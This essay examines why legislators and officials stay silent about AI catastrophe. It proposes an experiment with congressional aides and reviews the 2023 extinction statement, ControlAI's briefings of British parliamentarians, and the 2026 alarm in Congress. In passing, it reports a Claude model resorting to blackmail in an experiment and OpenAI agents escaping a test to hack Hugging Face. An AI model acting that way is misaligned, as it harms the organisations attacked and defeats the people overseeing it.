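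A Czech study found a clearer effect on behaviour. Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed nearly 10,000 doctors in 2021. About 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only about half did. People who learned the true figure were about four percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, and the difference lasted for months. But people can get vaccinated privately, without having to tell their colleagues.

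The results on climate change may not carry over to AI. People had heard about global warming for decades, so they had little to learn from one more message, whereas an official who has never heard of loss of control could learn much more. But the accurate message about AI, that about half of the researchers who answered one survey put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, is less striking than the 97% consensus among climate scientists. Opponents can also answer it with the 3% figure.

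No published experiment appears to have told officials what AI researchers think and then measured what they were willing to say in public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did survey people before and after they heard about the subject, but the audience, at Harvard, had chosen to attend, and its median estimate beforehand was already between 40% and 60%.

### A study that could separate the mechanisms

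Researchers could test the mechanisms directly with congressional aides, who are numerous and easier to recruit than members. They would first survey aides anonymously, asking whether they think AI could cause a catastrophe and how many other aides they think agree. They could use the list experiment described earlier to check whether aides hid their views even in the anonymous survey.

A few weeks later, the researchers would invite the aides to sessions of about ten people and randomly vary what they learn. Some would get no information, and some would read a neutral page explaining what an AI catastrophe is. Some would learn how AI researchers had answered the AI Impacts question, and others how their fellow aides had answered the anonymous survey.

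The researchers would also vary whether each aide knows that the others received the same information. In some sessions, each aide would read the information on a sheet of paper, knowing that other people's sheets might differ. In others, a researcher would read it aloud to the whole room.

Before any discussion, each aide would report her own view again, estimate how many people in the room were worried, and say how confident she was that the others had received the same information. She would then decide whether to sign a real open letter about AI catastrophe. All the aides would decide at once, so nobody could wait for others to go first. Half of the letters would cite prominent scientists, and the other half would make the same claims without citing them.

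This design would avoid the weaknesses of the Thomas and Arias experiments described earlier, because aides have careers at stake and would decide before talking to one another.

These comparisons would separate the mechanisms:

| Comparison | Mechanism it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral page or no information | Attention | Aides who read the page sign more often, without becoming more worried |
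| Researchers' views or the neutral page | Authority | Aides who learn the researchers' views become more worried themselves |
| Colleagues' views on paper or the neutral page | Corrected perception | Worried aides who had guessed too low sign more often |
| Colleagues' views read aloud or on paper | Common knowledge | Worried aides sign more often after hearing them aloud |
| Letter with or without the scientists | Cover | Worried aides who know the researchers' views prefer the letter that cites them |

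The researchers should also compare hearing the AI researchers' views aloud with reading them on paper. If more of the worried aides signed after hearing the views aloud, but their estimates of how many colleagues worried were no higher, that would support the idea that they needed others in the room to respect their concern but not to share it.

Suppose about 20% of worried aides sign the letter whether they read their colleagues' views on paper or hear them aloud, even though those who hear them are much more confident that everyone in the room knows. Common knowledge would then have added nothing, which would refute the common-knowledge account for these aides and this letter. If both groups signed more often than aides who had read the neutral page, corrected perceptions of colleagues' views would be enough to explain the increase.

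Supporters of the account could still say afterwards that the letter was too radical, or that aides feared their bosses rather than one another, so researchers should get them to agree in advance on what result they expect. If reading the figure aloud made aides less willing to sign, that would also count against the account. It might, however, fit Pinker's view that people sometimes avoid common knowledge, or the finding that Hong Kong students left protest to others.

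The study would also be uninformative if few aides were worried, since there would be no hidden concern to release.

Showing that an effect is absent takes a much larger sample than finding a large effect. Suppose the true share who sign is 20% in both groups. The researchers would then need around 500 worried aides in each group to rule out a difference of more than about five percentage points. If 40% of aides are worried, they would need 2,500 aides for this one comparison, or about a fifth of all those in Congress.

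Detecting a large effect would take fewer aides. If reading the figure aloud raised the share who signed from 20% to 35%, a study with about 140 worried aides in each group, or about 700 aides in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both totals should be somewhat larger, because people in the same session may influence one another's answers. A study of 700 that found no effect would not refute the account, because it could easily miss an increase of five or ten points.

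Researchers could study legislators themselves, such as the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, many of whom attend the same conferences. Officials do take part in such research. Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that telling mayors about research on tax reminder letters made their municipalities about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

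**Spillover.** Aides share offices and group chats. If those who read their colleagues' views on paper later compared notes, they would soon know as much as those who had heard them aloud, and later differences between the groups would shrink. Aides should therefore decide about the letter before leaving the room. The researchers should also run the sessions close together and assign everyone from one office to the same session. Adam Zelizer arranged briefings on bills for randomly chosen members of an American state legislature and found signs that members' positions influenced those of nearby colleagues. Such influence is interesting in itself, but it makes the difference between the groups harder to interpret.

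It would be unethical for the researchers to invent a reassuring figure. If the anonymous survey found that only 10% of aides were worried, the researchers would have to report that, and some aides who had guessed higher might become less willing to speak. The figure should come from the whole survey, because a count of the worried people in a ten-person session could expose someone.

The letter creates the greatest risk. It has to be real for signing it to have consequences, but an aide who signs could damage her career because of an experiment. The researchers should tell her beforehand that they may ask her to take a public position. After the session, they should explain the whole design to everyone, share all the information, and let people withdraw or add their names before publication.

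The researchers should also offer aides letters on other subjects, such as data centers and chip exports, so that the session doesn't feel like a recruitment drive. This matters more if a campaign group pays for the study. Aides who suspect that the researchers want signatures may sign to please them or refuse out of annoyance, and neither reaction would reveal much about common knowledge.

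## Three cases tested against the theory

Nobody has run an experiment like this on aides or legislators. The best substitute for now is to look at times when officials had some reason to start talking about AI catastrophe. Three such times are recent and fairly well documented: the period after the 2023 statement, a campaign that briefed British parliamentarians one by one, and the alarm in the US Congress in September 2026.

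### After the 2023 statement

Almost no legislators signed the 2023 statement. According to a 2026 assessment of ControlAI's work, co-written by lgonza of the campaigning group Torchbearer Community, Ted Lieu was still the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk when ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024. He may not have been quite the only one, since some eminent scientists also sit in the House of Lords and could have signed as scientists.

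Lieu is a poor example of an official who spoke up because of the statement. He has a degree in computer science, and in January 2023, four months before the statement came out, he wrote in *The New York Times* that AI freaked him out.

Governments reacted more visibly than legislatures. In March, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. When a reporter asked her about the statement, she gave a sober answer and said of AI that "we must first mitigate its risks". Rishi Sunak wrote that the British government was "looking very carefully at this". That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

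The statement does not deserve all the credit for this, because officials were hearing the same warning from several sources. Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement was released, and the official account of their meeting already mentioned existential threats. ChatGPT was six months old, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.

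Cover and attention explain their statements fairly well. The press secretary spoke because a reporter had asked, and von der Leyen used the experts' own words. Common knowledge should have led a group of worried legislators to start speaking at about the same time, because each could now count on the others. There is little sign of that. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios", where senators could see which colleagues had come to listen, but no wave of speeches followed.

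Much of the official talk then faded. Sunak lost office in July 2024, Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and a few weeks later Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When members of Congress began discussing AGI again in June 2025, Transformer noted that Washington had had similar discussions in spring 2023.

The silence was never complete. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it at all costs. García Martínez quotes his speech, which attributed the warning to an international report led by Bengio. An official would cite the report whether he wanted cover or had been convinced by it.

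By mid-2025, a few ministers and members of Congress had spoken plainly, but most had not. The statement had failed to end officials' silence. Nobody had measured how many of the silent officials were worried, however, so there is no evidence from this period that they were hiding concern.

### Why publish more statements?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble also listed creating common knowledge as an aim, this time of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. If the 2023 statement had already created common knowledge, it is not obvious why anyone needed two more.

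One answer is that the texts are about different things. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the sentence about extinction but not the call for a ban. A reader could know that they took the risk seriously, and that everyone else knew it too, without knowing how many experts would support stopping them. The title of the 2026 letter suggests a third subject, how fast companies develop their most capable systems.

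The 2025 statement also had different signatories, including Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. A Republican who dismisses Hinton may still listen to Bannon, and an admiral may listen to Mullen. But all three had left government, so their signatures revealed little about the views of serving officials.

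Common knowledge also fades as a group's membership changes. More than half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the House of Commons, so MPs had to re-establish whatever had been common knowledge there in May 2023.

Or perhaps the statement never became common knowledge among officials. ControlAI's staff were showing the list of signatories to British parliamentarians in 2025, and García Martínez reports that some reacted with surprise and even discomfort. Their surprise implies that they had not known about it, so the statement was not even mutual knowledge two years after it made headlines around the world.

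### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to members, offered each a 45-minute briefing on extinction risk, and asked those who came to sign a public statement.

The text, which lgonza reproduces in full, first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

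The first sentence of this statement only reports that Nobel Prize winners have said something like AI could kill everyone, so a member can sign it without saying that she thinks so herself. If she belongs to the Labour Party, the last sentence only asks her own government to keep its word. Signing is still a public act on an odd subject, but the wording makes it about as safe as it could be.

Most members knew little about AI when the briefings began. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only "somewhat familiar" with it, and that most of them had done little more than use a chatbot for simple tasks like getting help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assured the team that if a company's AI became too dangerous, its board would stop it.

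García Martínez found that she could not make the case on her own authority. When she said that AI might cause extinction, members asked her how, and she had to start explaining superintelligence to people who had never heard of it. So she began with the 2023 statement and its signatories. Members scanned the page, and sometimes one remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Some objected that technology executives were hyping their own products. She answered that Bengio and Hinton had signed too, and that employees had given up large sums in company shares to speak out.

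By mid-May 2025, a third of the members she had met had signed. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

These accounts fit ignorance better than hidden worry. Someone who has secretly feared AI catastrophe for years might be relieved to see Hinton's name, or might ask which of her colleagues had already signed. The members García Martínez describes were just learning that people had this worry. ControlAI's own annual review likewise describes members who had never heard of the danger before a meeting and supported the campaign by the end of it. Andrea (2026) calls the problem an "awareness gap" in that review.

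The early signatures are also hard to reconcile with a strong fear of colleagues. A single conversation was enough to persuade the first members to sign, even though hardly anyone else had. In Granovetter's terms, their thresholds were close to zero.

Comparing the two houses of Parliament gives a rough test of whether fear of voters kept parliamentarians quiet. Most peers keep their seats for decades without facing an election, so if it did, they should have signed more readily than MPs. García Martínez briefed about as many peers as MPs, and lgonza reports that the 93 Westminster signatories are split almost equally between the houses. If ControlAI kept briefing the houses equally, the peers and MPs it briefed signed at about the same rate.

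None of this rules out hidden worry. The 80–85% figure measures familiarity with AI, and a member can know little about a technology and still fear it. A worried member might also pretend to be surprised in front of a stranger, to avoid admitting that she had known about the danger and said nothing. The members who never answered ControlAI's emails could include both the most dismissive and the most afraid.

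One detail in García Martínez's account does look like pluralistic ignorance. At the outset, people told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. They were wrong, and if other advocates believed the same thing, some may have toned down their warnings needlessly. But this was a mistake about what parliamentarians would accept, and it isn't evidence of what parliamentarians believed about one another's views.

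Signing was also much easier than doing anything else. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It had 11 co-sponsors, some of whom may not have signed ControlAI's statement, while about 46 MPs had signed the statement by early May. Two debates in the House of Lords are further evidence that at least some members were willing to keep talking.

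### Did signatures bring more signatures?

If members were waiting for one another, each new name should have made the next one easier to get. The published totals allow a rough estimate of the pace:

| Period | New signatories | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 4 |
| Mid-May 2025 to January 2026 | About 86 | 10 |
| January to early May 2026 | At most 15 | 5 or fewer |

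The first figure is a third of García Martínez's 70 or so briefings, and it could be too low if other members signed without a briefing. The second comes from Andrea's total of "110+" for January 2026.

Sign-ups sped up during 2025 but slowed in 2026, when the list was longest. In a cascade, they should have kept speeding up as the list grew, at least until willing members ran out, and more than nine in ten members of the two houses had still not signed. The totals are poor evidence for or against a cascade, because they also depend on how many briefings ControlAI held. By early 2026 ControlAI was expanding in Canada, Germany and the United States, and members of the Scottish and Welsh parliaments were busy with the elections of 7 May.

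The share of members who said yes is a better guide, and it rose. If ControlAI held 160 meetings, the lower bound lgonza gives, and 48.5% of them produced a signature, it gathered about 78 signatures. If about 23 of those came from the first 70 meetings, the other 90 produced about 55, a success rate of roughly 60%.

This change could have happened because a longer list of colleagues reassured later members. It could also have happened because the staff improved with practice, as García Martínez says they tried to, or because AI became more impressive and was more often in the news. Some members who declined in early 2025 may have signed later, which would make the change look larger than it was.

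By the same arithmetic, successful briefings don't account for about 47 of the 125 signatures. lgonza attributes only five to ten to emails from constituents. The rest may include members who supported the campaign before they met its staff. These members didn't need a 45-minute explanation of the danger, so they are the most likely to have been worried already or to have followed a colleague, and it would be worth asking them which.

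All of these figures come from people with an interest in the campaign. García Martínez and Andrea work for ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and includes some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI also commented on their draft before publication. lgonza and the co-author disclose these ties and invite criticism, but they also conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. Outsiders can check the public signatures, but not the success rate or the estimate of how little members knew.

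### Congress before September 2026

Members of Congress were already discussing superintelligence in public when Soares wrote about their private fears. The House hearing in June 2025 was officially about competition with China. But Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail. The publication Transformer wrote that such a discussion would have been "unthinkable just months ago".

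Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Officials rarely state a second-order belief, and by doing so in front of the whole committee, Johnson made it harder for any frightened member to think she was the only one. He was guessing, and nobody appears to have polled the committee to check.

The roundtable in April 2026, ten months later, covered a wider range of worries. According to his office, Rep. Dave Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for what AI would do to people in members' districts. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

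Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed in the possibility of destruction "in any way". He may have been prudent, since asking a question lets a member find out whether the experts will back him on an embarrassing subject before he commits himself. He may also have simply wanted to know. Either way, a Republican could ask about the end of humanity in front of colleagues five months before the subject went viral.

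### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. Over three years he had worked at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. He gave up his equity when he left. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what he wrote. He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

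Coxon also made a claim about preference falsification, though he did not use the term. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that "I hear the same people express fear privately". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

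Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. Another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that it could happen within a few years.

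Hubinger had written about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so his reply didn't reveal a hidden belief to people in his field. Most members of Congress had probably never heard of him. To them, he was a current employee endorsing an alarming claim about his own company, which is harder to dismiss than the same claim from someone who has just quit.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Sanders invited his colleagues to a closed briefing with Hinton and other speakers, and some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats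 up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

Many people spoke within days of one another, after a public event that each knew the others had seen, and in this respect the episode resembled a cascade. But Coxon and his colleagues had revealed the private fear of AI developers, so, as with the 2023 statement, a worried senator learned nothing directly about her fellow senators.

It is also unclear how many of the speakers were discussing AI risks publicly for the first time. Lieu, Moran, Sanders and Ro Khanna had all done so before September, and by mid-2026 CeSIA had counted 40 members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. If the dozens who spoke in September were largely the same people, Coxon's post made them more outspoken but prompted few others to speak up.

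### The attack, the election and the news

Besides Coxon's post, another possible cause was an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Congress had begun to respond weeks before Coxon resigned. On 23 July Lieu and Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the attack. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and referred to the attack, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports.

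Reports conflict about what prompted another bill. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people close to the negotiations who said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill that Klobuchar and Cruz were working on with John Thune, the Senate majority leader. But Thune had said in July that a bill would address AI's "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Probably the senators already had a bill under way, and the uproar gave them a reason to hurry.

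The attack gave officials new evidence as well as changing the mood. An official who had thought loss of control was science fiction now had a real example of AI agents doing what nobody had authorised, and could reasonably become more worried without changing her beliefs about her colleagues. Some responses in Coxon's week were explicitly about the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley, for instance, announced an investigation of OpenAI's part in it.

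Still, the attack does not explain the timing of the calls for action. It had been public for more than six weeks when Coxon resigned, and dozens of calls came only after that. Members' return to Washington does not explain the timing either, since the House was in recess that week and many members responded on social media, as they could have done in August. Most likely, the attack made Coxon's warning believable, and people then saw the attack as part of something larger because of his warning. His post described the attack as a warning shot.

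**The election.** Members were also two months from an election in which voters cared about AI. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Bill Foster told Politico that AI was among the top issues voters raised with him back home. It was a good issue for Democrats to run on because Republicans controlled Congress and had done little about it. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed".

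This helps explain why most of the speakers were Democrats. It can't explain why they spoke in the second week of September, because everyone had known the election date for years. An election can also end silence for reasons unrelated to colleagues, since a member who finds that her voters are worried no longer has to fear their reaction if she speaks.

By 11 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), and reporters were asking politicians about extinction. The responses fit the attention explanation, which predicts that some people will dismiss the risk while others warn about it. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the situation "scary stuff" on daytime television, and several powerful people said they were not worried at all.

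Attention and common knowledge are especially hard to separate here, because a post with 150 million views creates both. Members' public statements offer a clue. A senator who spoke up because she learned that others shared her fears might mention that colleagues were coming to her with the same fears. But the statements mostly cite insiders and experts. Sanders, for example, later told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say AI can't be controlled.

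### Who stayed unmoved

Trump told one reporter, "It's going to be fine," and predicted there would always be a way to stop a dangerous AI. The Republican leaders of Congress did not treat the matter as an emergency. Johnson agreed that AI needed guardrails but said in a television interview that the country must not "lose our edge" over China, as The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* reports.

Other Republicans scoffed at the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). A Republican who had hoped to use Anthropic's researchers as cover would have found little protection within her own party.

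At the Pentagon, the chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the dangers. Michael was not a neutral judge of a warning from Anthropic, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company over military use of its AI, and the two sides were in court. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, called AI a race that the United States must not lose, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that an out-of-control AI could damage the Pentagon just as it could any other organisation.

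Like the press secretary's laughter in 2023, Michael's speech probably made private fears harder to voice, because everyone in his department who followed the news now knew where its leadership stood.

There is one report of hidden concern inside the administration. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI progress running out of control, while "most of the administration is accelerationist". The article, *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026), does not quote Bessent himself. The source, whose industry was trying to influence regulation, may have wanted to believe in a powerful ally, which is a good reason for caution. If the source was right, Bessent is the sort of official the theory describes, a senior figure more worried than the president he serves.

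### From irritation to a new caucus

By late October many officials were tired of hearing company leaders talk about doom. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see the executives as a political liability. Even officials who favoured AI wished the executives would "shut up and just build their products ... safely".

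The people Curi quotes were annoyed for different reasons. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, thought the industry was bungling its attempt to sell AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Khanna, who had called for a federal AI regulator in September, objected that billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe. His complaint is compatible with being very worried about AI. Moreno's is not an obvious sign of hidden fear, though someone who wanted to keep an uncomfortable subject off the agenda might say the same.

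Anthropic had also irritated officials for more specific reasons. One official accused the company of "hiding the ball" over incidents involving its models and government websites, though Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews. The company then drew a backlash by proposing a bill that defined a catastrophic AI incident as one causing at least 50 deaths.

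The irritation suggests that officials can lose the cover that AI executives once gave them. In 2023, the executives' names helped make a strange claim respectable. By October 2026, an official who repeated it risked sounding like a spokesman for companies that both parties distrusted.

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. Because the poll question combined AI with data centers, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about their electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction.

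Attention soon moved to a scandal over Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, and its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. If September's speeches had been only a reaction to the news, talk of AI catastrophe should have died away, but some of it continued. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, demanded that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence top the party's agenda from "day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House bill she supports would create a new department to oversee AI, and people who recklessly broke some of its rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

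More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three leaders. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the caucus will help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Unlike Coxon's post, the caucus makes it common knowledge among its members which colleagues care enough about AI safety to join. But it also promises to protect American leadership in AI, so joining doesn't prove that a member fears extinction.

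The dispute over jurisdiction also continued, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a select committee on AI.

By early December a few Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt the development of the most advanced AI. He said that even people in the "let it rip" camp knew their position was untenable, and that once it broke it would "break dramatically". He was describing Republicans who already doubted what they said in public, and predicting a cascade. The article doesn't endorse his forecast. He may be right, but a campaigner has a strong incentive to say so, and nobody has surveyed those Republicans anonymously.

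### What each case supports

| Case | Best-supported mechanisms | Main difficulty | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2023 statement | Cover and attention | Officials were hearing similar warnings from other sources | Anonymous surveys of legislators from before and after May 2023, including what they thought their colleagues believed |
| ControlAI's briefings | Authority, with cover in the wording of the statement | The figures come from the campaign and its allies | What members believed before the briefing, the date of each signature, and whether the member had seen colleagues' names |
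| Congress in 2025 and 2026 | Attention and cover, with some authority | The Hugging Face attack and the election could explain much of the response | The date on which each member first spoke publicly about loss of control, and anonymous answers from before and after 8 September 2026 |
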